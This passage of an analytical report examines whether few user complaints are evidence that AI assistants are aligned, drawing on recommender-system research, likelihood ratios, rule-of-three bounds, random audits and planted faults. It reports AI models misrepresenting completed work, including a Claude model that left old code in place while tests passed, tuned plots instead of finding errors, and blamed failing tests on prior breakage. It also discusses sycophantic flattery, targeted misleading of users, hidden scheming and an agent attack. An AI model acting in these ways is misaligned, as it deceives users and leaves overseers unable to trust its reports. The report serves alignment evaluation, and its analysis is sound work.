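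| Change to the platform | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Content stays interesting for longer | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Content hooks system 1 80% of the time | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Content hooks system 1 90% of the time | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

The second and third rows have the same session length, but the user benefits far more in the second. A platform that measured only time spent could not tell the two changes apart. If it kept making its content more compulsive, sessions would lengthen until the net benefit became negative and users quit the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

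In the model, the company wants to make users happy and goes wrong only because it treats use as a sign of enjoyment. A company that earns money from advertising has a further reason to prefer longer sessions. The model also treats system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, which is a value judgment. Someone may enjoy an hour of silly videos and see nothing wrong with it afterward.

For assistants, the model's most important assumption is that system 2 can judge what it gets from the content. The model can explain why someone chats with a companion bot until three in the morning and regrets it, but it doesn't cover flattery that still seems like good advice after careful thought, because system 2 is mistaken too.

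### Quality, surveys and long-term retention

Companies can also score content for quality, for example by training software to recognize clickbait or by checking whether a website gets many visitors from outside the platform. Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases in which a short test gave the opposite result from a long one.

| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks | Watch time had recovered and risen above the comparison group's after three months |
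| Facebook removed some quality measures from one group's ranking | The group saw about 0.4% more posts after one month | The group was less active after two years |

People seem to click on clickbait for a while, then lose interest in a site that keeps disappointing them. Companies typically test a feature for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, so a company relying on such tests would probably have rejected YouTube's improvement and kept Facebook's clickbait. OpenAI's concern about short-term feedback after the April 2025 GPT-4o update fits this pattern.

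Measuring retention over a longer period can reveal content that eventually disappoints users, but not content that harms them while they continue to enjoy it. Cunningham's *Ranking by engagement* distinguishes low-quality content, such as scams and misleading headlines, from "sensitive" content, such as hate speech and extremely partisan politics. Removing low-quality content usually helps retention, but removing sensitive content often hurts it, and users often say they like such content.

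Surveys about individual posts can add information that clicks don't contain. Five of the seven platforms in the workshop used them in ranking. Platforms usually send them to a random sample of users, which avoids depending on people who volunteer their opinions. But few people see a survey, so companies predict everyone else's answers. One platform said the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers was only about 0.2. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

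The evidence on whether surveys favor accurate content is mixed. Cunningham writes that people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". Yet in a 15-day Facebook test, using predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to help rank political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12%. Cunningham and colleagues found that survey answers usually correlate with quality, but some platforms had tried different wordings until a question matched their existing quality scores. Former employees have said that Facebook chose "Is this good for the world?" partly because it matched those scores. Such a match therefore doesn't show that users can generally recognize quality when a company asks them.

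On most platforms, only a few percent of users touch controls such as "see less like this", though more use the button for following accounts. Meta found that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn that setting on, while 35% left the counts hidden when that was the default. Even a small number of clicks can still be useful. When Facebook used signals such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post to predict dislikes, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

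### Experiments with different feeds

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* whether less divisive feeds would drive people away. They gave 9,386 people a browser extension and randomly assigned them to keep their usual Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or see one of five alternatives. The alternatives promoted posts such as constructive comments, reliable news or content likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. The extension ran on desktop computers for up to six months around the 2024 US election.

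On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That is roughly how much the gap has grown every two and a half years in recent decades. Time spent on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, while time on X rose by 0.32. People reported slightly worse experiences on social media, and their well-being didn't measurably change.

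These effects are small, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropouts differed between groups. Still, the results show that time spent, reported experience and effects on society can change in different directions. A company that chose the best feed by time spent on X would have picked a different one from a company that asked its users. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, a set of notes on an experiment on the social network Bluesky, reports that another alternative ranking gave people a more accurate idea of social norms without making the platform less enjoyable.

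### How far the comparison with assistants goes

Feeds and assistants both learn from reactions that people give before they know whether the content was good. Cunningham argues that this works for jokes and pictures, which people can judge at once, but not for factual claims. Retention can correct some of these mistakes, and Meta chose hearts as a signal for its chatbot partly because they correlated with retention. A false flight booking resembles clickbait, since the traveler eventually finds out and may stop using the assistant. Flattery is closer to the sensitive content that people enjoy and return to. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study had not tired of it after three weeks, so a longer A/B test might only increase the flattering version's advantage.

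An assistant also writes a new answer for each user, whereas a recommender can only choose among posts that people have written, although those people learn what gets attention. Training an assistant on approval can therefore change the tone of its answers, the claims they make and what they leave out. For example, it can write flattering comments about a user's own business plan.

This also makes each answer harder to evaluate. If 100,000 people see a post and 1% like it, the platform has 1,000 reactions. It can check whether people with different politics liked the post, which several companies have found to be a good sign of quality. Most answers from an assistant have a single reader, who probably leaves no rating. A reward model therefore has to generalize from ratings of other answers, and it may learn that highly rated answers tend to agree with the user.

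But assistants often do work that a developer can check without asking the user. Software tests can show whether a coding agent fixed a bug, and a booking system can show whether a reservation exists. A developer could penalize false claims of success even when users give them a thumbs-up, much as YouTube demotes some videos that viewers like. Advice about a marriage or a quarrel can't be checked this way. A developer could ask users whether they want more answers like the one they got, but using their responses may mainly filter out criticism of them, much as using the Twitter users' responses filtered out attacks on their own side.

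Assistant developers could fairly easily copy two practices from recommender systems. They could survey a random sample of users instead of relying on volunteers, which would correct for differences in who chooses to rate but not for problems users fail to notice. They could also look separately at the users most exposed to a problem. Cunningham and colleagues describe a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the most exposed 5% of users rather than the average user. The same approach would suit an assistant that harms only a small group of users, like the one in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

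## Whether few complaints are evidence that a model is aligned

OpenAI alone has more than a billion active users, but the complaints about misbehavior that researchers have counted number only in the thousands. A model is aligned if it genuinely tries to do what it is supposed to do. Whether the small number of complaints shows that current models are mostly aligned depends on how many complaints there would be if they weren't.

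### The argument and its defenders

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Assistants serve vast numbers of people.
2. If assistants often acted against those people, many would notice and say so.
3. Few people say so.
4. Therefore, assistants rarely act against their users.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, use similar reasoning against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict that AI trained with current methods will develop alien goals and eventually kill everyone. They argue that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training, yet "rarely, if ever" catch it plotting to kill everyone. They compare distrusting a friendly model to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies wants to poison the office. They accept that flattery and reward hacking are real problems, but expect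 developers to keep fixing them by releasing models, seeing what goes wrong and patching it.

In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues more broadly that models are getting better at following their developers' intentions, that their written reasoning is mostly honest, and that nobody has seen them scheme to take over the world. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

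In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, relies mainly on automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke bad behavior from another and a third grades the result. Scores improved a lot during 2025, which Leike says is consistent with users' impressions.

None of these writers relies on complaints alone. Some view current models favorably but still worry about future ones. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*.

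### How the premises hold up

A large number of users doesn't guarantee that an assistant has been tested thoroughly. For example, when a million people ask it for recipes, we learn little about how it would behave if it managed their savings.

How often people complain depends on the product. Accusations of deception or manipulation seem to be rare in app-store reviews of general assistants, but Tang, Chen and colleagues found thousands of objections to coding agents' false reports.

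The weakest premise is that people would notice misbehavior and speak up. In the e-book experiment, fewer than one person in ten detected the assistant's steering when it hid its intent, and Google's developers rated fewer than 1% of turns. It is reasonable to expect users to notice and report an assistant that deletes their files, but not one that flatters them.

Even if few complaints mean that a model rarely misbehaves, rare misbehavior can still harm many people when the model is widely used.

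### When silence is evidence

Silence is evidence of alignment only if it is more likely when a model is aligned than when it isn't. The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

likelihood ratio = probability of few complaints if the model is aligned ÷ probability of few complaints if it misbehaves

Suppose an aligned model has a 0.9 probability of drawing few complaints, since even a good assistant sometimes gets unfair ones. If a model that often misbehaves in ways users notice has a probability of 0.05, the likelihood ratio is 18, and getting few complaints is strong evidence against that kind of misbehavior. But a model that misbehaves just as often without users noticing might have a probability of 0.85. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so getting few complaints hardly helps distinguish it from an aligned model.

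The table starts by treating all three possibilities as equally likely. All the numbers are invented.

| Possibility | Probability before | Probability of few complaints | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 33.3% | 0.90 | 50.0% |
| Often misbehaves, and users notice | 33.3% | 0.05 | 2.8% |
| Often misbehaves, and users don't notice | 33.3% | 0.85 | 47.2% |

Few complaints raise the probability that the model is aligned from a third to a half, which is somewhat reassuring. But nearly all of that gain comes from ruling out visible misbehavior, and unnoticed misbehavior also becomes more likely.

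*Missing data as data* illustrates the same point with burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglary, burglary is probably rare there, but the same answer from only 10% of them would mean much less. This works because people usually know when they have been burgled. Even a survey of every user of an assistant would miss the deceptions that nobody had recognized.

The cookie comparison has a similar weakness. A generous coworker and one who plans to poison the office next year would both bring harmless cookies today, so eating them safely doesn't tell the two apart. People trust the coworker because they know from experience that very few coworkers are poisoners. Barnett and colleagues think models deserve some initial trust too, partly because training shapes a model's behavior much more directly than evolution shaped ours. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, and a lack of complaints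 can't settle how much initial trust models deserve.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much users' reactions reveal about misbehavior. OpenAI used models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. Conversations with these signs were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec.

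Suppose users' moods worsen in 10% of conversations, and 2% of those conversations contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. The overall violation rate is then 1.1%, only slightly higher than the 1.0% rate in conversations where the mood did not worsen. Those conversations would contain about 82% of the violations. Mood can help a developer decide which conversations to read first, but a good mood is very weak evidence that nothing went wrong. Sheahan also reports some faults that users did not appear to notice.

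### How much misbehavior zero reports allow

The formula from the beginning of this report can also set an upper limit on misbehavior when nobody reports any. Let *n* be the number of interactions, *m* the misbehavior rate, *q* the noticing rate and *r* the reporting rate. Each interaction has a probability of *m* × *q* × *r* of leading to a report, so:

probability of no reports = (1 − *mqr*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*nmqr*)

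This probability is 5% when *nmqr* is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). If *m* were any higher, there would be more than a 95% chance of at least one report. With 95% confidence, then:

*m* < 3 ÷ (*n* × *q* × *r*)

For a million interactions and a reporting rate of 1%, the limit depends heavily on the noticing rate:

| Noticing rate | Highest misbehavior rate consistent with zero reports |
|---|---|
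| 0.5 | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 3% |
| 0.001 | 30% |
| 0 | No limit |

A million interactions without a complaint show that misbehavior is very rare if users notice and report half of it, but if they report only one case in a thousand, the assistant could have misbehaved in about 3,000 of those interactions.

When a trial finds no cases of a side effect, medical researchers use a simpler version, the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends first asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance recommends the rule for side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale and advises against estimating their frequency from voluntary reports.

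A developer would make that mistake by dividing 3 by the number of conversations and ignoring how often users notice and report misbehavior. For a million conversations, the result would be 0.0003%, which is 200 times too low even if users noticed half of all misbehavior and reported 1% of what they noticed.

More users lower the limit. With a billion interactions, a noticing rate of 0.001 gives a limit of 0.03%, which is the best argument for being reassured by a large number of users. But the 3 in the formula applies only when there are zero reports, and every popular assistant has had some. With ten reports, the 3 becomes about 17, which makes the limit nearly six times higher.

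### What the limit assumes

The formula depends on how often users notice misbehavior and how often they report what they notice, and nobody has good figures for either. If users notice misbehavior a tenth as often as assumed, the true limit is ten times higher. The formula also assumes that every report is recorded and classified correctly, and that enough time has passed for harms to become apparent.

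The formula also assumes that interactions are independent, but some people complain often and others never do. Suppose 20,000 people have 50 conversations each, and the assistant misbehaves in every conversation with 20 of them. That makes 1,000 cases, or 0.1% of the million conversations. If users noticed half the cases and each noticed case had a separate 1% chance of being reported, we would expect five reports, and the chance of none would be only 0.7%. But if 1% of people report problems and everyone else never does, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 would report anything. With no reports, the formula would put the misbehavior rate below 0.06%, although the true rate was 0.1%.

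The formula also assumes that no reports are false. This doesn't matter when there are zero reports, because false reports could only have raised the count. In practice, a developer gets to zero by dismissing some complaints as mistaken or irrelevant, such as those that cite a chatbot's confession. If it also dismisses a few genuine complaints, the count should be above zero and the formula's limit is too low.

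### Work that looks finished

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, disputes that current models are well aligned. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he reports that the models he uses often exaggerate what they have achieved, play down problems, and stop early but claim to have finished. He mainly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and saw these problems most on difficult tasks whose results are hard to check.

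In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can work on other tasks while it waits for something. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. The model's report described the old functions as deliberately kept "for backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the conversion, it answered that it hadn't. A user who trusted the passing tests would have had no reason to complain.

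Other users report similar problems. The LessWrong discussion of Greenblatt's article quotes Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who wrote a paper with Claude's help and found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make his plots match instead of looking for the errors. A programmer in the discussion says that several times a week Opus 4.6 breaks something and then claims, without checking, that the test was already failing.

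Greenblatt gives several reasons not to generalize too far. He pushes models to their limits and often lets them work for long periods without supervision, so he expects fewer problems in ordinary programming. He can't always distinguish dishonesty from lack of skill, and he has not seen Anthropic's models tell clear, obviously intentional lies. He also gave a 70% chance that these exact problems would be greatly reduced within a year. Anthropic has since released newer models, and a commenter notes that the company claimed improvements in many of these behaviors with Opus 4.7.

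### Why training can make silence less informative

Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is how developers grade difficult work during training. A grader that can't check the work, like a user rating an answer, rewards it for looking successful. A commenter on his article adds that training favors looking successful because it usually takes less effort than succeeding.

A lack of complaints can become weaker evidence of alignment when developers use complaints to decide what to fix. Suppose an assistant has 100 kinds of fault, and users notice 60 of them. If the developer fixes those 60, complaints stop but 40 faults remain. The assistant is much better than before, but the lack of complaints makes it look better than it is.

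### Models that behave well only for now

A model might also behave well because that currently serves some aim of its own. Greenblatt imagines two futures that would look the same from outside as long as no model was caught scheming. In "Lurkville", models are secretly scheming and waiting for a better opportunity, while in "Easyland" they have no such plans. A lack of complaints is equally likely in both, so it isn't evidence for either one.

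A lack of complaints does count as evidence against schemers too clumsy to stay hidden. In his replies on LessWrong, Greenblatt says that in October 2024 he put the chance that a future model would scheme at about 4%, with incompetent schemers making up two-thirds of that chance. He now considers the model he had in mind significantly more capable than Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most advanced model that April. If people always caught incompetent schemers and never caught competent ones, seeing no scheming would lower the 4% to about 1.4%. Researchers would probably catch more of them than users would, so even this reduction wouldn't come mainly from the lack of user complaints.

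An employee of an AI company argues in the same discussion that skeptics treat visible failures as bad news about alignment but don't treat the absence of expected failures as good news. He accepts that the problems Greenblatt describes are real and more common than he had thought. But some people had expected models this capable to seek power, subvert oversight or secretly steer unrelated conversations toward causes the models favor, and he sees no sign of this.

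He is right that if discovering a scheme would make someone more worried, looking for one and not finding it should make them less worried. How much less depends on how likely they were to find a scheme if one existed and how worried they were to begin with. Greenblatt partly agrees but changed his mind only slightly, because he had already estimated about a 2% chance of scheming in models at the level of Mythos Preview. Their exchange took place three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so neither could take that attack into account.

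### What optimists can reply

Market pressure gives companies a reason to fix misbehavior without waiting for complaints. A business that relies on a coding agent loses money when the agent fakes its results, and may switch to another provider. Greenblatt expects this pressure to reduce problems that customers can easily notice or measure. He is more doubtful about work that even experts struggle to evaluate, since companies can sell such work without knowing whether it is good. Leike likewise reports little progress in 2025 on tasks that are both difficult and hard to judge.

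Expert users can protect others by catching faults that novices miss. Suppose 1% of users are experts who notice half of the misbehavior they encounter and report 20% of what they notice, while everyone else notices nothing. A million interactions with no reports would then suggest that the assistant misbehaves in at most about 0.3% of interactions. This estimate holds only if the assistant behaves the same way with experts and novices, and both groups use it for similar things. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, an assistant learned to mislead only the users who would reward it.

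Some harms also come to light later, when somebody looks up an invented citation or a company finds that its software never had the security review an agent claimed to have done. With enough use, someone should eventually discover almost any common deception that leaves evidence, but there may still be very few reports. Suppose an assistant misbehaves in 1% of a billion interactions, users notice one case in 100,000, and they report 1% of the cases they notice. Users would then notice 100 of the 10 million cases and report one. The developer could take that report seriously and search its logs for similar cases, but it could easily dismiss the report as a misunderstanding.

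The best argument for treating few complaints as evidence of alignment is that they agree with other evidence. That evidence includes Leike's audits and an OpenAI study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), which compared two very different ways of ranking models. In the first, 15 models from four companies wrote new replies to ordinary conversations in the WildChat collection, and an OpenAI model checked the replies for misbehavior. The second used scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, which uses invented scenarios to provoke serious misbehavior. Eleven of the 15 models had Petri scores, and the two methods ranked them almost identically, with a correlation of 0.973.

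Sheahan and Carroll warn that this agreement may mean less than it seems. Both rankings could mostly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts or poor handling of uncertainty, rather than rare and dangerous ones. The OpenAI grader may also have favored models that follow OpenAI's own rules. Even so, agreement between tests from two competing companies is better evidence than a lack of complaints, because neither test depends on users noticing misbehavior.

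Audits can also miss the conditions in which problems occur. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved much worse than Anthropic's published evaluations had led him to expect. He attributes the difference partly to his unusual tasks and partly to Anthropic tuning its models too closely to its own measures.

### Which claims silence supports

Silence supports a claim about an assistant only if users would probably see and report the problem were the claim false.

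| Claim | What users would experience if it were false | Support from few complaints |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant doesn't often insult people or ignore orders to stop | They would see it immediately | Strong |
| It doesn't often claim to have done work it hasn't done | They would find out only when they checked or needed the work | Moderate if they check, weak if they don't |
| It doesn't often flatter people into bad decisions | They would usually like the advice | Almost none |
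| It doesn't secretly favor certain products or opinions | They would see an ordinary answer | Almost none |
| It would behave just as well with more power or less supervision | They would have nothing to see yet | Almost none |

Even the strong support in the first row applies to users on average, not to a small group who rarely complain.

### Random audits

A developer could make silence more informative by looking for misbehavior itself. If it reads a random sample of conversations, it no longer depends on users to notice or report anything, only on how often its grader catches a real problem:

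*m* < 3 ÷ (conversations read × share of misbehavior the grader catches)

If a grader that catches half of all misbehavior finds none in 100,000 conversations, the upper limit on the misbehavior rate is 0.006%, at 95% confidence. A million conversations without complaints give a limit ten times higher, 0.06%, even if users notice half of all misbehavior and report 1% of what they notice. The developer would still have to check whatever the grader flagged for false alarms.

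Sheahan and Carroll tested whether outsiders could usefully estimate how often models misbehave without access to private conversations. They took about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the final reply, and graded the results for 19 kinds of problem. They compared the rate of each problem with OpenAI's estimate from actual ChatGPT use. About 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of 11 of the ChatGPT figure, which is accurate enough to distinguish common problems from very rare ones, but not to compare two similar models on one kind of problem.

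The estimates had errors about 37 times as large for six problems related to agents as for the others. These problems included lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, the two closest to the false flight booking. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools, so auditors would need a collection of agent sessions to measure these problems well.

Developers could also ask models directly about their work more often. When Greenblatt asked whether a model had completed all its instructions, it usually admitted that it hadn't. A product could send this question automatically after every long task and show the user the answer. A separate model can review the work too, but Greenblatt's reviewers often missed cheating unless he told them what kind to look for. Such checks may also become less reliable if developers train models to do well on them.

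### Delayed surveys

Users may be able to judge an answer later even if they can't now. One comment on Greenblatt's article says a strategy memo, for example, is much easier to evaluate after six months, when its predictions have come true or failed. The commenter suggests that an assistant could offer to check back after six weeks and ask what worked.

Suppose a developer surveys a random sample of users this way, 2,000 people reply, none reports misbehavior, and 30% of affected users would have recognized it by then. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ (2,000 × 0.3), or 0.5%, on the share of affected users. This assumes that people who reply are like those who don't. Users who left because of a bad experience may be less likely to reply, so the developer should contact them too.

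As in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, waiting helps mainly when users learn the outcome in the meantime.

### Planted faults

To measure directly how often users notice and report faults, a developer could plant harmless ones and count the reports. For example, it might recruit volunteers and have an agent falsely claim to have saved some practice files. If it planted 1,000 such faults and received 20 reports, users would have noticed and reported about 2% of them. If a million ordinary interactions then produced no reports of similar faults, the developer could estimate that such faults occur in no more than about 0.015% of interactions.

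If users reported none of the 1,000 planted faults, the rule of three would put the share of such faults that get reported below 0.3%. Even a million interactions without a report then couldn't show that such faults occur in fewer than 0.1% of interactions.

Developers can test automated graders the same way without misleading anyone. Sheahan gave several OpenAI models a set of conversations that human experts had labeled for misbehavior. The set deliberately included a higher share of bad cases than ordinary use. Newer models found more of the known problems and judged their severity more accurately. Sheahan concluded that o1, which OpenAI had released about a year earlier, had not been good enough for this kind of audit.

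The results apply only to faults like the planted ones. People who notice a missing file may not notice a biased summary, so a developer would need to test for each kind of fault separately. Volunteers who know that an assistant might deceive them will probably check its work more carefully than ordinary users do. Testing users without warning them would be more realistic, but the developer would then be misleading its own customers.
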